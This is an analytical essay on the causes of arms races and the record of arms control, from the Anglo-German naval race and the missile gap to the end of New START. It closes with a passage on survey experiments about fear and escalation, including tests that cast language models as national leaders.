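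Fear and ambition are hard to separate in this document. Its full title referred to securing Germany against an English attack, and it said that a strong fleet would preserve peace. Bönker interprets the fleet as a way to force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world empire. Tirpitz later emphasised fear in his memoir *England and the German Fleet* (1920), in which he was defending his life's work after Germany had lost the war. He recalled a 1905 speech in which Arthur Lee, a British naval minister, said that the navy could strike before the other side had read about a war in the newspapers. That speech may have won support for the German navy laws of 1906 and 1908, but it cannot explain a plan that dates from 1900.

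Domestic politics mattered on the German side as well. Tirpitz remembered that in the summer of 1907 rival parties were already competing to champion a new navy law before his office had decided to propose one. Some historians treat such motives as the main cause. Schools History's *David Kaiser on the role of anti-socialist sentiment* describes Volker Berghahn and Hans-Ulrich Wehler's view that a landowning elite turned to world policy to escape the political effects of industrialisation. Technical change then intensified the race. The dreadnought reduced the value of Britain's many older ships, so a difference of four or five new ones suddenly looked dangerous. Tirpitz could also say that Britain had forced the new type on everyone.

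Germany began to build up its fleet because of ambition and domestic interests, while fear played a larger part in Britain's response. The two governments discussed limiting their fleets, but neither would accept terms it thought unfavourable.

### The bomber and missile gaps

In the mid-1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have a large fleet of long-range bombers. The Soviet Union built only a fraction of that number, but the supposed bomber gap helped the US Air Force get money for bombers of its own. Photographs from the U-2 spy plane, which first flew over the Soviet Union in 1956, helped correct the forecast.

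A second alarm soon followed, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and put the satellite Sputnik into orbit in October. In an estimate that December, American intelligence judged that the Soviet missile programme had "an extremely high priority", according to a later essay by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA, 1975). Published figures were much more alarming. In 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop, citing classified intelligence, wrote that the Soviet Union could have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963 against 130 American ones, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*.

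By the autumn of 1961 the United States was far ahead in ICBMs. Daniel Ellsberg, who had advised the government on nuclear war plans, later wrote that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about forty, figures quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. Military Wiki reports that the American intelligence estimate of September 1961 allowed for up to 25 Soviet ICBMs, still fewer than the United States had.

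Poor information made the error possible. The U-2 had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force argued that the missiles were in the areas it had missed. Photographs that showed no missiles could not refute this until they covered the whole country. Khrushchev also tried to make the Soviet force look larger. But assumptions mattered too, since British analysts who worked from much the same raw intelligence estimated the number of Soviet ICBMs more accurately.

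The American estimates may also have been an overcorrection. Wohlstetter (1974) points out in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* that the first Soviet ICBM test came earlier than intelligence officers had expected. They then overestimated Soviet ICBM deployment. They were more wrong about which missiles the Soviet Union would build than about the total number. The Soviet Union was concentrating on shorter-range missiles that could reach Europe, and the Americans underestimated its 1963 stock of these by about as much as they overestimated its ICBMs.

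The armed services disagreed roughly in line with their interests. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and ICBMs, produced high estimates. According to the Bulletin, the Army and Navy thought these estimates were exaggerated, but policy makers largely ignored their objections. The Army and Navy turned out to be right, but that doesn't show they were impartial, since they were competing with the Air Force for money.

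John F. Kennedy also used the "missile gap" politically, raising it in August 1958, shortly before he ran for re-election to the Senate, and again in the 1960 presidential election. The CIA's *Talking Paper on Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) acknowledges that the official estimates contributed to the crisis, but attributes it mainly to the shock of the Soviet advances and the public habit of comparing future Soviet missiles with planned American ones. The CIA was defending its own record, but the comparison was misleading, because it set a guess about future Soviet missiles against a published American programme that Congress could still enlarge.

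Reconnaissance then corrected the error in stages. In early 1961 the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, examined photographs from the Corona satellites. Gilpatric had firmly believed in the missile gap, but none of the pictures showed the large Soviet launchers. By September analysts had identified ICBM sites with confidence for the first time and could be surer how many there were, according to *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Agents and intercepted communications also helped.

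The new information did not stop the American build-up, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. McNamara gave the government's reason in a San Francisco speech in September 1967. He said that in 1961 the United States had no evidence that the Soviet Union meant to build a large missile force, but the Soviets had the capacity to build one, and a careful planner had to prepare for that. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. This is close to what Spicer wrote in 1909. Satellites could show how many missiles existed, but the Americans were planning for what they would need several years later.

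That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the Air Force had asked for many more Minutemen than it received and had strong support in Congress. Planners also had a technical reason to continue, since the Minuteman was easier to protect and quicker to launch than the first American ICBMs. Ambition could have had the same result, since a government that wanted superiority for its own sake would have kept building. But Wohlstetter found that American spending on strategic forces was high from 1956 to 1961 and then fell steadily. The fall fits the prediction that a fearful state will arm less once its rival proves weaker, though spending could also have fallen because missiles were cheaper to run than bombers.

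### Action and reaction in the missile competition

McNamara's 1967 speech became the standard statement of the action-reaction account, in which each superpower builds in response to what the other does or might do. He added that the reacting side would build too much because it had to plan for the worst. Domestic interests can also enter the cycle. In the same speech, McNamara argued against a large missile defence because the Soviet Union could overcome it by adding missiles, but then announced a smaller one against a possible Chinese attack. Many historians attribute that decision mainly to pressure from Congress and the armed services.

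Paul Warnke, a former Pentagon official, defended the same account in the 1970s. His best example began in the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union started to deploy missile defences. The United States responded with its own defences and with missiles that carried several warheads, which could overwhelm a defence. Moscow then began to do the same, as the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* describes. Warnke therefore suggested that the United States try restraint. But some American planners wanted multiple warheads simply to hit more targets with the same number of missiles, so Soviet defences were not the only reason for them.

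Proponents of the action-reaction account usually also claimed that American officials always overestimated the Soviet threat. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested this claim by collecting 51 long-range forecasts from the statements that defence secretaries presented to Congress between 1962 and 1972. Each forecast gave a low and a high figure, which he compared with later official estimates of what the Soviet Union had deployed. He preferred these statements to intelligence reports because they gave precise numbers and the secretaries used them to justify weapons programmes.

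| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle of range too high | Top of range too high | Middle of range as a share of the real number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | |

In 42 of the 51 cases, the real number matched or exceeded the top of the forecast range. The forecasts of growth were less accurate than those of totals, because analysts could already see many of the missiles that made up a total. After each forecast, the Soviet ICBM force grew on average three times as much as the midpoint of the range predicted.

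Wohlstetter blamed American underestimates of Soviet missile growth on a belief that the Soviet Union would want only enough missiles to destroy a few American cities. In April 1965, when the Soviet Union had around 200 ICBMs, McNamara told an interviewer that there was no sign it was trying to match the American force. It had 570 by the middle of 1967. Officials then expected the growth to slow, and underestimated it again. Embarrassment over the missile gap, an earlier overestimate of Soviet forces, probably encouraged them to guess too low.

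These results refute the claim that the United States always overestimated, but they are weaker evidence than 51 independent errors would be. Many of the forecasts concern the same Soviet build-up, so one wrong assumption could have made most of them wrong. The forecasts also start in 1962, just after the missile gap ended, and exclude short-range forecasts, which were more accurate. In a second article, Wohlstetter (1974) defends excluding them, arguing that long-range forecasts matter most for decisions about what to build.

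He also counted launchers and aircraft, which is a poor way to measure how well the weapons worked. During the 1970s many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability", a period in the early 1980s when Soviet missiles would be able to destroy American ones in their silos. Podvig concludes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that this window never existed, because the United States had seriously overestimated what Soviet ICBMs could do. American officials could therefore underestimate the number of Soviet missiles and later exaggerate their quality. Anyone could show threat inflation, or its opposite, by choosing the right measure.

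The forecasts alone do not show whether each side reacted to the other. Wohlstetter points out that a high estimate may discourage a response, since a defence against an overwhelming attack looks like a waste of money, while a low estimate may encourage an ambitious programme. He also criticised a 1958 study by the National Planning Association for ignoring the limits on such reactions. In Richardson's terms, the study included each side's reaction to the other but nothing to restrain it. It supposed that the Soviet Union might need 50,000 to 60,000 missiles to destroy 4,000 Western launchers, which might then drive the West to build half a million. At the prices of the time, half a million missiles would have cost more than the annual output of the United States.

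Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, questioned whether the action-reaction account explained Soviet behaviour. He told Congress in 1979 that the Soviet Union kept building weapons whether the United States built more or cut back. If he was right, American restraint of the kind Warnke proposed would have achieved little. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research institute, complains that critics have used the account since the early 1960s to oppose new American weapons, with little attention to the historical record.

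Brown's remark fits both Soviet ambition and a powerful arms industry that kept its factories busy whatever Washington did, but it doesn't rule out fear. The rapid growth in Soviet ICBMs after 1965 came a few years after the American build-up, about the delay one would expect if Soviet leaders had decided to catch up and then had to design and build the missiles. The Soviet Union later had more ICBMs than the United States, which is harder to explain as catching up, although its leaders also had to think about China and Western Europe. Testing the remark would require Soviet records of what leaders expected from the United States when they approved each programme.

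No single explanation covers this competition. The sequence of defences and multiple warheads seems to have been driven partly by fear and partly by technical momentum, while the size of the Soviet build-up suggests ambition or domestic interests as well. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but described each superpower as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programmes. That attention makes it unlikely that the two build-ups were independent, even if neither government simply copied the other.

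### Famous scares as a selected sample

Historians remember the naval scare and the missile gap because the forecasts were dramatic and wrong. Suppose that out of every 100 estimates of a rival, 25 are much too high, 25 are much too low and 50 are about right. If only the high ones cause public alarm, a history of alarms will include only overestimates, even though governments underestimated their rivals just as often. Low estimates are easier to forget because they rarely lead to a slogan or an emergency vote.

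Governments also underestimated their rivals in several of the cases above. According to Bönker, British naval planners worried more about France and Russia than about Germany until well after 1906, although the German navy laws of 1898 and 1900 were public. American officials underestimated the Soviet Union's medium-range missiles in the same years that they overestimated its ICBMs. A government that learned only from the missile gap would discount every warning, which is roughly the mistake Wohlstetter thought American officials made in the 1960s.

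A decision can also be reasonable even when the forecast behind it is wrong. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort, mainly because it would take too long to affect the war. The Bulletin counts this as a mistaken race, but accepts that the scientists were right to go ahead given how little they knew. A better test of an estimate is whether officials looked for evidence against it and changed their plans when they found some. The Admiralty did poorly at weighing such evidence in 1909, when it had Dumas's innocent explanation but preferred a more alarming one. McNamara and Gilpatric did better in 1961, at least in checking the photographs themselves.

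Deception is another source of error. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to gain influence without paying for the missiles, and his boast helped to justify the American build-up that he then had to face. The Bulletin, in a warning about claims of an "AI gap" with China, cites a similar point about AI by the engineer Missy Cummings. Advances in AI are fairly easy to fake, so a state that fakes one could lead others to spend heavily on copying something that does not work.

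Leaders may also use fear to justify what they already want. Tirpitz presented a plan for world power as protection against attack, and the missile gap was an ideal issue for an opposition politician. Public speeches are therefore poor evidence of motive. Private letters are better, especially when the writer had nothing to gain from the reader. The evidence is also stronger if the policy hurt the leader politically, as McKenna's could have. Even then, domestic interests may play a part, because a sincere official may believe most readily in the threats that suit his department.

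Gaps in the archives affect these judgements. Only one of the reports that Dawson forwarded from a contact in Germany in 1909 survives, and the paper that would show how the Admiralty first learned of Krupp's expansion is missing. American censors have removed passages from the 1961 estimate, including some about how the new evidence was obtained. The surviving documents are often memoranda that one official wrote to persuade another, so they may exaggerate the writer's fear as well as the rival's strength. The best check on both is the records of the state that supposedly posed the threat, but outsiders cannot read those records during a current arms race.

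## What negotiation records show about arms control

Negotiation records show what governments asked for and what they refused, and internal papers sometimes show why. These records are the best evidence on how states that still feared each other could agree to limit their weapons. But Soviet records are sparse, and rivals that never negotiated left no negotiation records.

*To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the American-Soviet nuclear competition, in which the two sides negotiated for decades, with a nineteenth-century naval race in which Britain and France never discussed limits. It tests whether the difference came from the standards by which rivals compared their forces, their intelligence about each other, or the place of the arms race in their wider relations. Only the last mattered much. The naval race was largely separate from the rest of British and French diplomacy, while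 nuclear weapons were central to relations between the superpowers. Two cases cannot prove a rule, but they suggest that good intelligence does not lead governments to negotiate, even if they need it to reach agreement once they do.

### Battleships and inspectors between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers of five victors of the First World War, who wanted to avoid an expensive race. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a review of past agreements for the Center for a New American Security, gives the ratio of permitted tonnage as 5 each for Britain and the United States, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy.

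The treaty provided for no inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman find that governments thought they did not need them. Battleships were enormous and took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would report a new one long before it was ready. The British Admiralty wrote of ship numbers and gun sizes that "there can be no real doubt as to the facts in such matters". A navy might hide a small excess in tonnage, but not enough to matter. The scare of 1909 supports the Admiralty's view, since Germany's early orders soon became known.

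Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Maurer (2018) points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that this gave Japan a substantial advantage near home.

Governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but agreed on none. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked such limits. Allied officers had supervised German disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and both Britain and France thought the system had worked. France insisted on inspection in any wider agreement because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany was still the weaker power.

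Britain refused to open its forces to inspection. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain was partly worried about France, a friendly state. It had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help protect France from a German attack, and inspectors would have revealed that Britain was in no condition to do so. American officials similarly feared that Japan would find out too much about the defences of the Philippines.

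This is good evidence that inspection was an obstacle, and it explains why governments could limit ships but not aircraft. It is weaker evidence that inspection was the main obstacle, because France wanted Germany to stay militarily inferior and Germany wanted equality, a dispute that inspection could not have settled. Hitler took Germany out of the Geneva disarmament conference in October 1933.

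The naval limits lasted 14 years. The London Naval Treaty extended them to smaller warships in 1930, but Japan had long resented its ratio. It left the talks on renewal and let the treaties expire in 1936. The bargain had been possible because the limits were easy to monitor, but monitoring could not keep Japan in it once Japan wanted a larger navy more than it wanted limits on other countries' navies.

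### Fear of war and the test ban

Fear of a rival can lead to restraint as well as to arms, depending on how the rival can respond. In the First World War, Germany rushed to develop poison gas partly because it feared that France would use an effective gas first. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that false American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have added to this fear. By the Second World War, all the major powers had gas. A 1925 treaty banned its use, but many governments had declared that they would observe the ban only as long as their enemies did. Britain and Germany never used gas against each other in battle, because each expected retaliation and neither expected gas to decide the war. Japan used small amounts of gas against China, which had none.

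Germany followed a similar pattern in its bombing. It bombed Warsaw at the start of the war, when Poland could hardly retaliate, but held back from deliberate attacks on British civilians for almost a year. In August 1940 German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and the restraint ended. Because the same government treated the two enemies so differently, fear of reprisal explains its restraint better than law or conscience does. The episode also shows how easily an accident can end an arrangement that rests on fear.

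The Limited Test Ban Treaty is probably the clearest case of fear of war helping to produce an agreement in peacetime. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in August 1963, about nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Talks on a complete ban had begun in 1958 but had stalled over underground tests, which instruments could not always tell from earthquakes. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States wanted at least seven. The treaty left out underground tests and so needed no inspections, because each side could detect the other kinds from a distance.

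The best reason to think the Cuban missile crisis helped bring about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is that the Soviet Union had rejected a similar ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to set up a direct communications link, which is useful mainly to governments that worry about a war neither intends. But other things had changed too. The Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China, which was developing its own bomb, and radioactive fallout had alarmed the public in many countries. The three governments that negotiated the treaty also gave up little by signing it, since they could still test underground and continued to do so.

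Fear of war was not enough to produce a more difficult agreement. In 1964, two years after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on nuclear missiles and bombers. In 1972, they agreed to a similar limit on missiles in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I), which stopped the construction of new launchers for intercontinental missiles. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, but by 1972 both countries also had new leaders and the Soviet arsenal was much larger.

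### One treaty with three aims

In May 1972, the same month as SALT I, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. The worry was that a government with such defences might strike first, destroy many of the enemy's missiles on the ground and rely on its defences to stop the rest. If both sides remained vulnerable to retaliation, neither would have reason to attack.

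That argument was only one reason for the treaty. Maurer distinguishes three aims of arms control, each based on a different view of why wars happen.

| Aim | Supposed cause of war | What arms control should do | What supporters saw in the ABM Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Groups with an interest in military power | Cut weapons and weaken those groups | A first step towards deep cuts in nuclear weapons |
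| Stability | Weapons that reward attack | Limit those weapons | A permanent limit on a dangerous technology |
| Advantage | Aggressive states | Keep more peaceful states ahead | A temporary brake on Soviet defences while American ones improved |

These views roughly match three of the rival explanations of arming: domestic interests, fear and ambition. The ABM Treaty is a useful case because American officials supported it despite disagreeing about the cause of the problem.

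President Lyndon Johnson had first proposed limits in the mid-1960s because he wanted to avoid the cost of a race in missile defences and feared conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. Nixon, who took office in 1969, wanted defences. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed a twelve-site system called Safeguard and believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce something far better than the Soviet Union could build. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought any such system would be dangerous and wanted a ban.

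Opposition in Congress broke the deadlock. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 over the first phase of Safeguard, and the vice president had to cast the deciding vote. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that they would not get all twelve sites and began to favour strict limits, because these would hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress would fund. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea at once.

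Laird and Packard soon regretted it. When it seemed that Congress might pay for more sites after all, the Defense Department asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. American negotiators later reduced this to two to one, but the Soviet Union still insisted on equality. The department then suggested letting the United States place thousands of small interceptors around its missile silos while the Soviet Union kept only its site at Moscow. Nixon decided that only equal limits were negotiable, and the treaty allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one.

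The Defense Department still got much of what it wanted from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty allowed research and some testing, although a complete ban would have been easier to verify, and it let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. In the 1980s supporters of disarmament also came to support the treaty, arguing that limits on defences made cuts in offensive missiles possible. By the late 1990s many who sought advantage thought missile defence technology was ready, and North Korea and Iran had given them a new reason to deploy it. President George W. Bush announced the American withdrawal in December 2001.

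This history makes it risky to treat a signed treaty as proof that two states shared a goal. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote privately in 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". American leaders feared war, but they also had a tight budget and hoped to get ahead later. Much less is known about why Soviet leaders signed.

### From satellites to inspectors

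SALT I and the ABM Treaty relied on unilateral monitoring, which suited both sides. As early as 1951, a CIA report had warned that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but also reveal more American secrets. The United States also objected to inspections in the talks that led to the 1971 Seabed Treaty, which banned placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. Soviet negotiators wanted all seabed installations open to inspection, which Scharre and Lamberth note would have given Soviet officials access to other American military installations there. The treaty left each side to do its own monitoring.

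Satellites were less useful for monitoring intermediate-range missiles, which were small and travelled on mobile launchers that crews could move at night. In the first round of talks on these missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at almost any missile site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial methods. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

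The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States had narrowed its demand for factory access to a single missile plant. A sensor there could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but American officials judged that the inspections would catch enough.

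Inspectors also had to distinguish between two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the solution, a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The SS-20's three warheads produced a different pattern from the SS-25's one, so inspectors could identify the missile without opening it. A narrow measurement like this can ease the transparency-security trade-off. It worked here because the two missiles differed in a physical property that was hard to disguise and revealed little else.

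The Soviet view of secrecy had also changed. Politburo records and memoirs indicate that Soviet leaders came to believe that their armed forces objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, add that earlier leaders had feared that openness to Western audiences would weaken the Soviet system's authority at home. A domestic interest had therefore looked like a security requirement, and new leaders could set it aside even though the military balance had changed little.

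Fear of war probably helped by giving Reagan and Gorbachev a reason to look for inspections they could accept. But Reagan already feared war before the first round ended without agreement, so fear cannot be what changed on the American side between the rounds.

The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. The United States formally accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014 and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Both governments had also complained that the treaty left China free to build the missiles it banned. The end of inspections may have made cheating easier, but Russia had openly questioned the treaty since 2007, so it also had a motive to cheat.

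### Biological weapons and Iraq

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to develop a new generation of biological weapons as it joined the convention. The programme became very large and continued into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992.

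The Soviet biological weapons programme continued after the United States gave up its own in 1969, which is some evidence against the view that restraint reassures a frightened rival. Soviet leaders may have doubted that the Americans had stopped, and they could not check. In that case, fear and the lack of inspection would both have contributed. But ambition and the interests of a protected weapons industry would explain the programme equally well, and the negotiation record is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

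After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons under inspections intrusive enough to threaten its government. Although this disarmament was imposed, the problem of proving compliance was the same as in arms control. Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors. Yet American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that it had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although Saddam Hussein hoped to revive them once sanctions ended.

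Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to fear for the regime's survival. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors wanted to see the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. The security service that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him personally. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to Saddam's security, and in captured recordings Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

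American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Before 1991 Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme, and inspectors had learned the extent of its biological programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. By 2002 American intelligence analysts had little direct evidence that the work continued, but they presumed it did, and Iraq's skill at concealment seemed to explain the lack of evidence.

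The recordings are strong evidence of Saddam's motive because they were private. Coe and Vaynman also argue, less convincingly, that the war would have been avoided if inspection had not been so dangerous to him. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and let them into presidential sites, but the United States invaded four months later, before the inspectors had finished. If American leaders mainly wanted to remove Saddam, proof that he had disarmed might not have prevented the war.

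### Why some limits last

Individual cases can support almost any lesson, so it helps to compare many. Scharre and Lamberth review more than forty attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster bombs. They argue that states want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. Whether states can keep to the limit depends on how clear the rule is, whether armed forces can follow it, whether others can see violations, and how many states have to take part.

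Clear bans have generally done better than rules on how to use a weapon.

| Weapon | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets | Ban on use in war (1899) | Most armies have kept to it |
| Submarines | Duty to warn merchant ships and protect their crews (1930, 1936) | Collapsed in the Second World War |
| Land mines | Rules on where to lay them and how to mark them (1980) | Many armies ignored the rules |
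| Anti-personnel land mines | Complete ban (1997) | States have removed over 53 million from their arsenals, but the United States, Russia and China never joined |

The submarine rules failed because crews could not follow them safely. A submarine had to surface to give a warning, which exposed it to merchant ships that carried guns or could radio its position. It also had no room for the crew of a ship it sank. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Germany ordered its submarines to obey the rules, but it began to relax the order within weeks.

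The two land mine agreements are a better test of whether clear rules help, since both cover much the same weapon. But the states that joined the ban often no longer expected to need mines. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left it, citing the threat from Russia. Their departure suggests the ban depended on low fear of attack as well as a clear rule.

Whether an arms control commitment is legally binding seems to matter little. States have broken binding treaties in wartime, while the superpowers held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs in large numbers even though no treaty prohibited it. The number of rivals matters more. The ABM and INF treaties and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe worked while two blocs held most of the military power, and broke down when other states became important.

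The review counts a limit as successful if states showed restraint, even if they would have done so anyway. This weakness is hard to avoid. No state has broken the ban on weapons on the moon, for example, but states have had little use for weapons there. Scharre and Lamberth also rate the biological weapons ban "generally successful, with some exceptions", though one exception was the Soviet Union, which had a huge secret programme. The rating is fair by number of states, but it would not have reassured anyone who feared the Soviet Union in particular.

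### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would still respect the limits. In the treaty's last years, each side therefore relied on its own monitoring and the other's assurances.

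Before New START expired, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new agreement. By August there was no dialogue, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In *Гатилов* (2026), Mamrov reported for Russian state media that Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva blamed the United States and said it was ready to return stored warheads to service and convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons. In November, Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026)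 reported that the CSTO, Russia's military alliance, regretted that the Russian offer had failed.

These are mostly Russian accounts, and Russia had an interest in looking like the more reasonable side. If they are broadly right, verification was only one of the difficulties. Keeping the old limits would have preserved the American position against Russia but not against China, which is building up its nuclear forces and has accepted no limits. The United States therefore had less reason to agree than if it had feared only Russia.

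Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, offers a more general explanation in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. Trachtenberg argues that Russia and China have no interest in stability as Americans understand it, because they want to replace the international order that the United States wants to preserve. In this view, arms control limits weapons without resolving the political conflict behind them. It works best between states that do not need it, a point Trachtenberg takes from the strategist Colin Gray. American officials hoped the ABM Treaty, the main historical example, would remove the Soviet Union's reason to build more offensive missiles, but the largest build-up of Soviet missiles able to destroy American ones came afterwards.

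Egel and Vaynman reply that rivals have reached agreements when relations were bad as well as when they were good, and despite past cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union concluded the INF Treaty in the 1980s even though the Soviets were violating the ABM Treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk and had broken the 1979 SALT II agreement by developing the SS-25. Their point about cheating is strong, but the INF Treaty is a less convincing example of agreement in bad times, because the talks failed when relations were at their worst and succeeded after Gorbachev had begun to improve them.

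The ABM Treaty also fits Trachtenberg's argument less well than it first appears. The Soviet Union may have signed to hold back American technology, but Laird and Packard supported limits to hold back Soviet defences. The treaty lasted almost thirty years without requiring either government to share the other's idea of stability. SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so much of the later Soviet build-up was in areas the agreement did not limit. Trachtenberg's account of why agreements end is better supported. Japan left the naval treaties and the United States left the ABM Treaty when each expected to do better without limits.

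A state that wants to change the international order may still fear nuclear war. In November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They also repeated that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Such a statement is easy to make, but a treaty among the three would be harder to verify than the test ban was. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images but not the warheads inside them, and China has never opened its nuclear weapons to foreign inspectors.

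## Experiments on fear and escalation with people and language models

An experimenter can describe the same international dispute to two randomly chosen groups, make the rival look more threatening to one of them, and compare what the groups recommend. Because the groups are chosen at random, a clear difference between large groups is good evidence that the more threatening description caused it. Historians cannot rerun the missile gap with a less alarming forecast, and military budgets depend on many things besides fear. The drawback of experiments is that the participants don't face a real war.

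Researchers have recently run similar tests on large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text. They give a model the role of a national leader or adviser and record its choices.

### Surveys in China and the United States

In the spiral model, governments frighten each other into arms races because they cannot imagine looking dangerous, so seeing a dispute from the other side should calm them. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, tested this with a paired survey experiment on the Chinese and American publics. They found signs of security dilemma thinking, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the rival's perspective changed people's policy preferences, but it often led them to favour escalation over cooperation.

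A plausible reason for this is that imagining a rival's point of view provides no new facts about the rival, so people probably rely on what they already believed. They may decide that the rival is frightened and that a concession would help, or that it is determined to win. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on American and Chinese patterns of perception, also warns that perspective-taking can make a conflict worse.

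The evidence is mixed. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that reanalyses survey and experimental data from the two countries, reports that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. Little of that effect came from a change in how people saw the security dilemma, and nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently. Whichever result holds, empathy is not a reliable way to reduce support for escalation.

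Bell and Quek tried other remedies in parallel surveys in the two countries in 2020 and 2023. They prompted respondents to think about the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, about trade, about nuclear weapons, or about the fact that each side may fear the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. The result for the first prompt is weak evidence against Jervis's view that distinguishing offensive from defensive weapons could ease the dilemma, because his argument was about the weapons states actually have, and the prompt did not change those.

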